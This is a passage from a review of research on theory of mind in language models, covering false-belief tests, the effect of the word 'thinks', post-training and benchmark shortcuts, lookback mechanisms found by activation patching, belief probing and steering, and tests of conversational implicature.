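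The dispute has continued partly because the two sides apply different standards. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) points out that researchers haven't agreed whether a model should match people's answers or the computations that produce them. False-belief tests can show only whether the answers match.

### Forty-one open models

Closed models like GPT-3.5 are poor evidence about next-token prediction, because outsiders don't know what they were trained on and companies eventually withdraw them. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models instead, 20 of them base models. Their 192 passages consist of 12 stories in 16 versions each. If one of the stories were about Tom, its versions would differ in four ways:

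- Tom either sees Maria move the keys or is out at the time.
- The last sentence either names a belief ("Tom thinks the keys are in the") or describes an action ("Tom goes to get the keys from the").
- Either the drawer or the coat comes first in the passage.
- Either the drawer or the coat comes last.

Every passage mentions both places twice, so a model can't succeed by counting words or by always choosing the most recent place.

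The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two places by computing the log odds:

log odds = ln p(drawer) − ln p(coat).

Positive log odds mean that the model gives "drawer", where Tom left the keys, a higher probability than "coat". If a model gives "drawer" 0.30 and "coat" 0.10 when Tom was out, the log odds are 1.10 and the answer is correct. If it gives them 0.20 and 0.15 when Tom watched, the log odds fall to 0.29. "Drawer" is still more probable, so the model gets this passage wrong, but what Tom saw has affected its prediction. Trott and colleagues call a model sensitive if its log odds are systematically lower when the character saw the move, so a sensitive model can still make many mistakes.

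Fourteen of the 41 models were sensitive. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest accuracy was 74.5%, reached by versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights, including the base model. Each of the 613 people in the comparison completed one passage, and 82.7% got it right. Larger models did better, by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, although the 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 did worse than the 13-billion one. Trott and colleagues also ran seven larger models, most with 70 billion weights or slightly more. All seven were sensitive, and the best scored 73.4%.

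The researchers then tested whether the models' predictions could account for people's answers. They predicted each person's answer from a model's log odds and from features of the wording, such as which place came last, and then added whether the character had seen the move. Adding this fact improved the predictions for all 41 models, so no model's log odds captured everything it contributes to people's answers. Even when a model gave two passages the same log odds, people were more likely to name the drawer in the passage where Tom was out. The best model's log odds accounted for 26% of the variation in people's answers from passage to passage.

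This result covers only a particular group of models, and the gap has several possible explanations. People may draw on something that text doesn't provide, such as years of dealing with others. Trott and colleagues take this possibility seriously because the models were trained on far more text than anyone reads in a lifetime. They also suggest that a reader has to build up a picture of the situation and of what each character believes, which may be hard to learn from text. Better predictors might also close the gap. The researchers left out the strongest closed models because too little is public about their training, and they accept that such models might do better. The experiment doesn't rule out next-token prediction producing human-level performance.

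### What the word "thinks" does

Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave the same 192 passages to 17 models and examined OLMo 2 more closely. Its developers published its training data, so the researchers could check that the passages weren't in it. They took the place a model gave the higher probability as its answer.

At the end of pretraining, the 13-billion-weight base model had an accuracy of 0.938 on false belief and 0.188 on true belief when the last sentence contained "thinks". Without "thinks", its accuracy was 0.542 on false belief and 0.896 on true belief. A test that used "thinks" with only false beliefs would therefore have made the model look far more capable than one that used it with only true beliefs.

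To make the pattern easier to understand, the table converts accuracy into how often each of the four sizes of the base model named the original place. Tom's drawer stands for that place in every story. In a false belief story the drawer is correct, so an accuracy of 0.938 means that the model named it 94% of the time. In a true belief story the drawer is wrong, so an accuracy of 0.188 means that the model named it 81% of the time.

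| Weights | "goes to get", Tom was out | "goes to get", Tom watched | "thinks", Tom was out | "thinks", Tom watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 23% | 29% | 25% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 0% | 56% | 31% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 10% | 94% | 81% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 25% | 98% | 65% |
| Always correct | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The 13-billion-parameter model named the drawer more often with "thinks" than with "goes to get", whether or not Tom had watched. This raised accuracy when the drawer was the right answer and lowered it otherwise. With "goes to get", the model named the drawer 44 percentage points more often when Tom was out than when he watched. With "thinks", the difference was only 13 points, or six of the 48 passages in each condition, which could easily be chance.

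Kouwenhoven and colleagues emphasise that larger models tend to get better at false belief and worse at true belief, but the table suggests a slightly more favourable reading. The smallest model's answers hardly depended on what Tom saw. In the largest, Tom's absence made the drawer 58 points more likely with "goes to get" and 33 points more likely with "thinks". Accuracy averaged over the four conditions rose from 52% in the smallest model to 73% in the largest. So in this family, larger-scale prediction training strengthened the tendency to choose the original place and also improved the models' grasp of who saw what.

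(The four accuracies for the 13-billion model average 64%, about ten points less than Trott and colleagues report for its released base version. The two teams computed the probabilities of words differently, and Kouwenhoven's version came from slightly earlier in training. One shouldn't read much into gaps of this size between studies.)

To explain why the verb "thinks" matters so much, both teams point to how people use it. If Maria says "Tom thinks the keys are in the drawer", her listener will suspect that they aren't there, or at least that Maria isn't sure, because if she knew they were there, she would more naturally say "Tom knows". In ordinary text, "thinks" often accompanies a doubtful or mistaken belief, and training on such text would teach a model to connect the two. The connection is a useful guide to what writers do, because a storyteller who bothers to write "Tom thinks" often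 has a mistake in mind. The 13-billion-parameter model goes wrong by giving this clue more weight than the plain statement that Tom watched.

People respond to the verb too. In the human data, "thinks" multiplied the odds of naming the original place by roughly 2.8, near the middle of the range for the 41 models. Trott and colleagues conclude that patterns in language could fully explain how strongly people react to "thinks", but not how strongly they react to what the character saw. Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model deserves credit for theory of mind only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. Adults don't quite meet that standard on these passages either. They find the true belief versions somewhat harder, though the difference is far smaller than for the models.

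To test whether the verb "thinks" drives the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues made a "think" steering vector from the activations at the last token of passages with and without the word. For each story, they built the vector from the other 11 so that it couldn't carry information about the story itself. In layers 10 to 12, adding the vector to passages without "thinks" raised accuracy on false belief and lowered it on true belief, as the word itself does. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, as expected, whether or not the passages contained "thinks". Unexpectedly, adding the vector to false belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the model slightly less accurate instead of leaving it near the ceiling, perhaps because the extra steering was disruptive.

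This is decent evidence that the contrast between the two kinds of sentence affects the answers. However, the sentences differ in more than the verb, since "goes to get the keys from the" also describes an action, and the vector may partly reflect that difference. Kouwenhoven and colleagues want to repeat the test with verbs such as "believe" and "assume". They also steered the 7-billion-weight instruction-tuned version, not a base model. The evidence that prediction training produces the effect comes from the table and from earlier training checkpoints of the base model, in which performance on true and false beliefs gradually diverged.

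Those earlier copies also show how late the ability develops. OLMo 2 passed 80% on a broad grammar test after 0.05% of its training tokens, but didn't rise above chance on false belief until 12.5%. Its grammar scores then stayed steady, while its false-belief scores kept fluctuating. This fits Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence, but leaves open what the model was learning in the meantime. It could have been learning to follow what characters see, or just how stories about hidden objects usually go. The passages were new to OLMo 2, but their format closely resembles the classic tests. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the next step is to train a model on text with all stories of this type removed.

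### What post-training adds

Trott and colleagues found that instruction tuning made no significant difference to performance on the 192 passages once they took model size into account. This is evidence that people's feedback isn't the main source of these abilities, because if it were, post-trained models should do much better than base models. The test used unfinished sentences, while assistants are trained to answer questions, but this mismatch doesn't fully explain the result. Rephrasing the passages as questions raised the average accuracy of the 21 instruction-tuned models only from 59.4% to 62%, and didn't help the best ones.

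Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that instruction tuning modestly improved performance overall and made models better at false belief when "thinks" was absent. Training models to reason at length before answering raised overall accuracy but made them depend even more on whether the sentence contained "thinks". In the largest OLMo 2, post-training clearly lowered accuracy on true beliefs.

Post-training can also make a model better at following a story but worse at predicting what a character will do. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) compared five base models of about 7 to 8 billion weights with their post-trained versions. In all five pairs, the post-trained version scored higher on plain comprehension and lower on predicting what a deceived character would do. For Llama 3 8B, comprehension rose from 0.56 to 0.85, and prediction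 fell from 0.36 to 0.20, where guessing gives 0.5.

A score of 0.20 is too low for guessing, so the model must have favoured the wrong answer. In one story, Lisa buys a herbal tea after reading the label, which doesn't mention that the tea contains a dangerous amount of a sedative. The right answer is that she will drink it, and the wrong answer is that she will return it and report the company. Returning and reporting it is what a sensible person would do after learning the facts, and what a helpful assistant would advise. Post-training may have strengthened a habit of choosing the responsible action without weakening any representation the model has of Lisa's belief, but this experiment can't distinguish that from a weakened representation.

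Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion weights directly on belief tests, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. On FANToM, a set of questions about who knows what in a conversation, accuracy rose from 20.5% to 91.5%. But on OpenToM, a set of stories left out of training, the trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, while the original model scored 59.2% when prompted to reason step by step. The improvement didn't carry over even to a new type of question about the FANToM conversations, which asked for a list of the people who knew something.

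The most suspicious result came from HiToM, a test of nested beliefs. A first-order question is about what Ann thinks, a second-order question is about what Ann thinks Bob thinks, and so on up to the fourth order. The original model did worse on higher-order questions, as people do. After training on the first three orders, the model scored 73.3% on first-order questions and 94.2% on fourth-order ones, which it had not been trained on.

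Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely explanation. In HiToM, naming the place where the object was when the first person in the chain left the scene gives the right answer to 95% of all questions, and to 99% of third- and fourth-order questions. This shortcut ignores everybody else's beliefs. Four of the eight sets of tests they examined had shortcuts. Questions about where someone believes an object to be were especially prone to them, and questions about intentions were less so.

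Zhong and colleagues then trained models on tests in which they had found no shortcuts. A 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4% to 83.1% with ordinary training on correct answers, and to 89.1% with reinforcement learning that used written-out reasoning. They report that reinforcement learning also carried over to unfamiliar tests better than ordinary training did. Training on a set with shortcuts raised the 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on that set from 62% to about 95%, but reduced its accuracy on HiToM from 43.6% to about 35%.

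The two studies are more compatible than their titles suggest. Both started with the same instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5 7B. Sarangi and Salam trained their models on tests that contain shortcuts, and not on OpenToM, whereas Zhong and colleagues trained on OpenToM itself. Together the studies suggest that rewards can teach a model a good deal about beliefs, but that a model will learn a shortcut instead if it earns the same reward. Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding models similarly learned a shortcut when trained with next-token prediction.

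### Reasoning models and larger models

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning ones on tests of theory of mind. The reasoning models had no consistent advantage, although extended reasoning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. They did better on ToMBench, which covers a wide range of mental states, but worse on ToMATO, which uses conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, which tests nested beliefs, and more reasoning effort seemed to lower scores there. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at the lowest effort setting and 0.693 at the highest.

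Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation is harmful on complex questions about beliefs, but a limit on output length may explain part of this result. Where possible, the researchers limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, or about 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. The errors of DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, were concentrated at that length, so some may have occurred because the model reached the limit before answering. This would also help to explain why the 8-billion-weight Qwen3's score rose from 0.481 to 0.706 when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens and made it answer. HiToM also has the shortcut that Zhong and colleagues found, so a high score on it doesn't necessarily show good reasoning about beliefs.

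o3 and o4-mini, the newest proprietary models in these comparisons, date from 2025, and the best models have improved a great deal since then. Their scores are a poor guide to how well a current assistant would do. The evidence on base models comes from much smaller systems. The largest OLMo 2 has 32 billion weights, and the largest base models in either of the 2026 studies have about 70 billion. A frontier assistant could get all 192 passages right without telling us whether its base model had already learned to give more weight to what Tom saw than to the word "thinks".

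## What happens inside a model when it tracks a belief?

A model could arrive at "drawer" in the story about Tom's keys in several ways, and a test score doesn't show which one it used. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used activation patching to trace how an open assistant, Llama 3 70B Instruct, tracks beliefs. In their account, the model labels the facts of a story as it reads, then uses those labels to retrieve the fact it needs when a question comes. They call this retrieval a lookback.

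### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Prakash and colleagues wrote their own set of stories, CausalToM, because changing a single detail in most existing tests makes nonsense of the rest. Each story has two characters, two objects and two states. In a typical one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model must say what one of the characters believes is in one of the containers. Bob believes the bottle holds beer but has no belief about what the cup holds, so the right answer about the cup is "unknown" unless the story adds that he can observe Carla's actions.

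Nobody in these stories has a false belief. Bob either knows about the coffee or doesn't, and nobody swaps the drinks without his knowledge. The prompt also states the rules, including that characters form beliefs only from what they do or observe. So CausalToM tests whether a model can keep track of who has access to which fact. Tom's story also requires the model to keep track of a belief after it has gone out of date.

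### How a lookback works

A lookback is rather like a cloakroom. The attendant writes the same number on a ticket and a hanger, and later uses the ticket to find the coat. In Prakash and colleagues' terms, the number is the source, the copy on the hanger is the address, the copy on the ticket is the pointer, and the coat is the payload.

The source is a piece of reference information, such as the fact that Carla is the second character. The model puts one copy, the address, beside the payload at an earlier token and another, the pointer, at the later token where it will be needed. An attention head compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens, attends to the one that matches, and copies its payload forward. Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this because they process each token without access to later ones, and labelling the facts is easier than preparing an answer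 to every possible question.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model labels each character, object and drink with an ordering ID, which marks whether it came first or second. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object. The model copies both IDs to the token "coffee", where they form an address, and from the question to the last token of the prompt, where they form a pointer. The pointer matches the address, so the last token receives the payload, "second drink". This step, the binding lookback, identifies the drink only by its order. In the answer lookback, "second drink" becomes the pointer, matches the same label at "coffee", and retrieves the word itself.

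If the question asks what Bob believes about the cup, "first character" and "second object" together match no address, which is consistent with the answer "unknown". If the story says that Bob can observe Carla, a visibility lookback changes this.

| Lookback | What the pointer and address share | Payload |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The order of the character and the object | The order of the drink |
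| Answer | The order of the drink | The drink itself |
| Visibility | A label for the sentence about who can see whom | Probably the order of the observed character |

The last payload seems to encode that Bob knows what Carla knows, which would let the model find the coffee through her. The evidence comes from blocking attention between sentences and checking which blocks make the answer wrong. Prakash and colleagues call this interpretation speculative.

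### The answer that neither story gives

The best evidence for the answer lookback comes from a patching experiment with a surprising result. In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer, and then Carla fills the cup with coffee, so the right answer about Carla's cup is "coffee". A second story reverses the order and changes the drinks. Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle, so the right answer is "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the second run into the first run, one layer at a time.

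When the researchers patched in those activations at layers 34 to 52, the model output "beer", which is the right answer in neither run. If the activations had contained the finished answer, the output should have been "tea". They contained the second run's pointer to the first drink, which is beer in the original story. A patch that only damaged the model would be unlikely to produce "beer" so consistently. When the researchers patched after layer 56, the model output "tea" in all 80 cases. So the last token carries a pointer in the middle layers and the drink itself in later layers, with the lookup in between.

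Another experiment tested whether the pointer and the address come from a common source. When the researchers changed the ordering IDs at the characters and objects in the story, the model's answer stayed the same, because the pointer and the address changed together and still matched. When they repeated this but held the activations at the drinks fixed, only the pointer changed, so it matched the wrong address and the model answered with the other drink.

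The visibility lookback passed a similar test. The researchers took a story in which the character can't see the other's actions and patched in activations from a story in which the character can. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink at layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between those ranges, neither patch worked alone, but both together did, as one would expect if the model needs the activations in the two places to match. Prakash and colleagues found the same mechanisms in Llama 3.1 405B Instruct and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct.

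### How far the result reaches

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories that the model already answered correctly. This selection is reasonable for studying how a model succeeds, and it excluded few stories here, since Llama 3 70B Instruct got 95% right without visibility sentences and 92% with them. But it can't show what happens when a model goes wrong, and models do much worse on harder stories. With three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models could solve the version in which nobody could see anybody else. None consistently solved the version with visibility sentences, so the first step to fail was the one that most resembles thinking about another person's point of view.

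Models may also need more than ordering IDs to track beliefs in longer stories, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that position becomes an unreliable cue in the middle of a long list.

Prakash and colleagues repeated some of the experiments on BigToM, an older set of stories that does contain false beliefs. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk, with or without Noor seeing. Swapping in the pointer from another story also worked here, at layers 33 to 51. For example, activations from an unrelated story whose answer was "thrilling plot" changed the model's answer from "almond milk" to "oat milk". But the directions that carried the pointer were quite different from those in CausalToM. The model seems to follow the same procedure in both sets but store the information in different places, so a probe trained on one might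 find nothing in the other. The researchers call these results preliminary.

### Reading Noor's belief and changing it

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, had already used the BigToM stories to probe a model for beliefs. They followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained linear probes on every attention head of Mistral 7B Instruct. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true, and another whether it was true as far as the protagonist (Noor, in this example) knew. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For the protagonist's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

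Noor's belief is harder to detect than it seems, because whether she would accept a statement depends on both which milk it names and whether she saw the swap. Neither fact alone predicts her answer. If she saw the swap, she accepts "almond" and rejects "oat", and if she didn't, she does the reverse. A linear probe only adds up evidence, so it can succeed only if the model has already combined the two facts. Its success is therefore good evidence that the model does more than spot words. It is less clear that the other set of probes detects what Zhu and colleagues call the model's "own" belief. Those probes detect what is true in the story, and a model can represent that without believing anything about a fictional pitcher.

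Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads along a direction for "true for Noor, false in fact". The table gives accuracy before and after.

| Model | False belief | True belief | Both versions of a story right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 33% → 66% | 95% → 85% | 31% → 58% |
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 47% → 74% | 73% → 63% | 37% → 38% |

Steering along random directions changed little, so the effect depends on which direction is used. Mistral's improvement looks real, because the share of stories it got right in both versions nearly doubled. That share hardly changed for DeepSeek, so steering may mostly have made it favor the outdated answer, much as Kouwenhoven's "think" vector did with OLMo 2.

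### One weight in 100,000

Researchers can look for the parts of a model that deal with beliefs by altering its weights and seeing which abilities suffer. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) estimated which weights matter most for false belief stories and excluded those that matter most for ordinary text. They then replaced the remaining belief-related weights with average values. Changing as few as 0.001% of a model's weights lowered its scores on Kosinski's tasks. The average fell from 66.9% to 43.4% for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and from 61.7% to 49.0% for the base version of Llama 3 8B, while random changes had no effect. These are the largest drops the researchers found after trying several numbers of weights, so they probably overstate the typical damage.

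The damage extended beyond false beliefs. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on stories about a misleading label barely changed, from 68.5% to 67.0%, but it fell from 94.5% to 69.0% when someone had told the character what was really in the container. The altered models also became worse at copying long sequences, and most did worse on a general knowledge exam.

Wu and colleagues trace the effect to rotary position encoding, which marks how far apart tokens are by rotating the vectors that attention compares. They found no such set of weights in Jamba, which doesn't use this method. The sensitive weights apparently help attention find the right earlier token. A lookback depends on that, but so does almost any other use of context, so it would be a mistake to call these theory-of-mind weights.

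### Looking for the same thing in base models

Prakash and colleagues did all their patching on post-trained models. They did give the CausalToM questions to some base models, with these results:

| Model | No visibility sentences: base | No visibility sentences: tuned | Visibility sentences: base | Visibility sentences: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.0% | 94.8% | 6.1% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.7% | 34.9% | 11.7% | 8.5% |
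| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6% | 72.2% | 29.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 86.5% | 96.2% | 43.3% | 91.2% |

Tuning greatly raised the Qwen models' scores. But the prompt is a list of six instructions followed by a question, the kind of text that post-training teaches a model to handle. When Trott and colleagues used unfinished sentences instead, tuning made no significant difference. The base models' low scores may therefore reflect difficulty following instructions more than difficulty tracking beliefs. The base version of Qwen2.5 14B does well enough, at least without visibility sentences, that researchers could look for the binding and answer lookbacks in it.

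*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) extended Zhu's probing to 12 Pythia and Llama 2 models, both base and fine-tuned. Probes recovered the character's belief more accurately from larger models, and fine-tuning also helped, especially in small models. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance, which rules out memorisation. However, changing the prompt could lower the probes' accuracy even when the right answer stayed the same. Prediction training seems to produce some representation of other people's beliefs, and fine-tuning makes it easier to recover.

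Comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B adds only limited evidence about how models track beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model not to claim consciousness also harms its theory of mind. They computed a direction for theory of mind and another for safety, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Tuning barely changed the similarity between the two (by 0.001, p = 0.956), but it made the direction for attributing minds to things such as animals and robots clearly more opposed to the safety direction. Removing the safety direction from tuned models had no significant effect on three tests of theory of mind.

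This suggests that safety training didn't affect theory of mind. It doesn't show that the base model already had the same representation of beliefs, because two directions can both change while the angle between them stays the same. Kim and colleagues also didn't look for lookbacks, and Llama 3 8B would be a poor model to start with, given its CausalToM scores before and after tuning.

The strongest evidence from base models concerns how they separate beliefs from facts. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts like "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and searched for small sets of directions that control the answer. Directions that changed the answer about Anna's belief also changed the answer about reality, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect in the base versions of Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral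 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The models evidently store a believed colour and a real colour in the same form.

A signal at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router, separates them. When they copied it from a text about someone's belief about a different object, in a third colour, the model switched in every case from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it to be, never to the third colour. The signal therefore carried an instruction to answer from the belief, not a particular colour. OLMo 2 7B also uses the router when it runs normally, since removing it cut accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect.

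Base models needed a few worked examples in the prompt before they answered both kinds of question reliably. Anna's belief is stated outright in these texts, but Steele and colleagues also tried texts in which the model had to infer a belief from which of two painters the character saw. Changing the painter changed Qwen2.5 7B's answer 99% of the time, so the model uses what the character saw, but they did not find where in the model this happens. Prediction training can thus give a model the means to store a belief and select it, but we don't yet know whether it also produces a visibility lookback.

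There are signs that models don't fully separate one character's beliefs from another's. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) followed OLMo 2 and Pythia through training and found that the models generally learned to answer questions about the situation before they passed false belief tests. But OLMo 2 13B's answers about the character who moved the object, and who always knows where it is, depended on what the other character knew. This wouldn't happen if the model looked up each character's belief separately. In Tom's story, the model would treat Maria as less sure where she put the keys because Tom was out of the room.

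### Is it reasoning about beliefs?

A sceptic could accept all the lookback experiments and still argue that the model is only storing and retrieving information. Retrieving "coffee" by its label requires no concept of belief, and in CausalToM the prompt supplies the rule about who knows what. The same mechanisms also serve tasks that have nothing to do with minds. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Sahin, 2026), the attention heads in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct that register a mismatch between a person's belief and the world mattered just as much when an outdated photograph replaced the person. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found that directions controlling answers about beliefs also control answers about fiction, the past and hypothetical situations, with no special place for belief.

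The other answer is that tracking a belief consists in doing this. The model represents what Bob knows separately from what is true, updates it when he can see what happens, and uses it to answer. The mechanism can be general and still track beliefs, since people also rely on ordinary memory when they work out what Tom thinks. Sahin's result counts in the models' favour in one respect, because memorising the classic stories would not explain why a model treats beliefs and photographs alike. On this view, the visibility lookback is a small inference that Bob knows about the coffee because he saw Carla, who poured it.

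The second answer seems right about representation, at least in the simple stories. But "reasoning" usually also implies combining a person's beliefs with their desires to explain what they do. For example, Tom goes to the drawer because he thinks the keys are there and because he needs them. The lookback experiments can't test this because the characters in CausalToM have no desires. Zhu and colleagues came closer when they found a direction using questions about beliefs, then steered the model along it as it answered questions about what the character would do next. Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40% on false belief stories and fell from 92% to 90% on true belief stories. The belief representation appears to feed into predictions of action, but with that much steering the model still got most of the false belief stories wrong.

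## Do models infer what a speaker means beyond the words?

To understand a speaker, a listener often has to work out why they said what they did. Suppose Maria asks Tom "Are you coming tonight?" and he replies "I have an exam tomorrow". He has only told her about the exam, but she will take him to mean that he isn't coming. The philosopher Paul Grice used the term "implicature" for a meaning like this, which a speaker suggests without stating.

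On Grice's account, people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant and clear, and to say as much as the situation needs. Maria could then reason as follows:

1. Tom's words don't answer the question.
2. He is presumably being cooperative, so they must have something to do with it.
3. People with an exam in the morning usually spend the evening revising or go to bed early.
4. Tom knows that Maria knows this, and expects her to draw the conclusion.
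5. So he means that he isn't coming.

Only the third step is about exams, and the others are about what Tom is trying to tell her and what he expects her to work out.

A model could give the same answer without any of this, by learning that people in novels and chat logs who mention an exam or an early start after an invitation usually turn out to be declining. In *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022) point out that texts rarely explain an indirect request but may well describe its result, such as someone closing a window after hearing "It's cold in here". So a model can often learn from the consequences of communicative intents, even if the intents themselves are absent from text, as Bender and Koller argue.

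Unusual situations can distinguish the two explanations. If Maria is on her way to the library when she asks, Tom's "I have an exam tomorrow" probably means yes. Tom can also cancel the implicature by adding "but I've finished revising, so see you at eight". A model that had only learned to connect exams with refusals would get both cases wrong.

### Early tests and the effect of fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues tested language models on seven kinds of pragmatic understanding, including white lies, indirect requests, metaphor and irony. In one story, a woman points at a full bag of garbage and asks her husband, "Are you going out?" The answer options include the intended meaning (he should take it out), the literal one (she wants to know his plans) and decoys that only share words or associations with the story. The best models came close to people on some tasks, and when they were wrong they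 mostly chose the literal meaning, as people do. The models did worst on humour, irony and replies that break Grice's rules of conversation, such as answering an awkward question by praising the coffee.

Removing the stories reduced accuracy most on irony for both people and models, so the models were using context. But the best models were still reasonably accurate on most tasks when the words in the stories were shuffled, which suggests that individual words revealed a lot about the answers. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models might be relying on such cues, or might have developed a rough theory of mind as a by-product of training. The study provides little evidence about pretraining, because its only base model, a very small version of GPT-2, performed at chance.

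In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) compared many more base models on 600 indirect answers similar to Tom's. In one, Esther asks Juan to a party and he says "I have to work". A model passes if it gives "which means no" a higher probability than "which means yes". Without worked examples in the prompt, base models scored between 51% and 61%. Guessing gives 50%, and people average 86%.

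The kind of fine-tuning mattered a great deal. Models fine-tuned on many tasks with a single instruction for each dataset did no better than base models. Most models fine-tuned with a separate instruction for each example scored above 70%, and GPT-4 reached 86.5% when it reasoned step by step. Companies had published little about how they trained these models, but one pair allows a fairly direct comparison. With five worked examples in the prompt, Cohere's 52-billion-weight model scored 65% before this second kind of tuning and 75% after. Ruis and colleagues concluded that large-scale pretraining alone had not yet produced pragmatic understanding, though it might at a much larger scale.

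That conclusion quickly became outdated. Yu, Zeng and colleagues gave the same test to newer base models in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* (2025). The table combines their results with the older ones, all from models tested without worked examples.

| Model | Stage of training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | Base | 57.7% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion weights | Base | 71.7% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | Base | 75.5% |
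| ChatGPT | Post-trained | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 | Post-trained | 81.8% |
| People | | 86.2% |

A base model with 7 billion weights now does about as well as ChatGPT did then, so prediction training can evidently teach a model to interpret many indirect answers. However, the test questions have been public since 2020, and some may have been in the newer models' training data.

Yu and colleagues also wrote a harder test, in which a model must explain why a speaker chose one reply over another. Asked "Are you going to the gym?", a colleague might say they've been slack lately, or might say "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both mean yes, but the second is a joke between people who know each other. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored the explanations out of ten. Base models with 7 to 8 billion weights averaged about 6, and fully post-trained ones generally scored 8 or more. When GPT-4.1 compared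 explanations from the base and fully post-trained versions directly, it chose the fully post-trained version's 80% to 90% of the time.

Some of this improvement probably comes from clearer writing. Post-training teaches models to write clear explanations that a reader will rate highly, and here the reader was a post-trained model. The 32-billion-weight OLMo 2 base model beat the version trained on example answers by 57% to 43%, and the post-trained model came out clearly ahead only after later training on preferences. On the tests in *PUB* (2024), a collection of pragmatic tasks, instruction tuning helped small models but made little difference to large ones. Post-training seems to help most when a model is small or has to write a long explanation.

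### Inference or association?

None of these scores shows how a model reaches its answer. Ruis and colleagues separated implicatures that hold almost anywhere from those that need context. Answering "Some" to "You know all these people?" means "not all" in nearly any setting. "I've gotta get up early" means "no" only because the question was about staying for a drink. Both GPT-4 and people did clearly better on the first kind.

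Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, found that models may not need the speaker's words for the first kind. Their test asks whether an implied statement is true. For statements such as "Not all places nail them for tax", Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got every item right after the researchers removed the conversation. The researchers suspect that models have strong prior beliefs about such statements. Statements with "not all" are also usually true. A perfect score on these items therefore doesn't show whether a model makes pragmatic inferences.

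The models did worse on conversations, which are a better test. On implicatures from real telephone calls, the best model got 60% right and people got 78%. Most models did worse than guessing, apparently because they were biased towards answering "false", perhaps by rejecting statements that were merely likely. People rated likelihood on a seven-point scale, so the comparison isn't quite fair to the models.

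Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues also tested cancellation, in which a speaker withdraws something they implied. For example, someone offers help and is told "I think C was looking for someone to do X", which implies that the person offering could do X. The speaker then cancels this by adding "Though they must be done by now". A model succeeds if it first accepts the implied statement and then gives it a lower probability. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, succeeded on 76% of invented conversations and 40% of real ones, compared with 90% and 72% for people. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, left its judgement unchanged after 96% of irrelevant remarks but revised it correctly after only 32% of cancelling ones.

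GPT-5.4 also made the right change after only 32% of remarks that strengthened the implicature. Its low scores may partly reflect a coarse measurement, because the researchers estimated its probabilities from ten sampled answers. If all ten were "true" to begin with, further evidence could not raise the estimate, and a small loss of confidence could easily go unnoticed.

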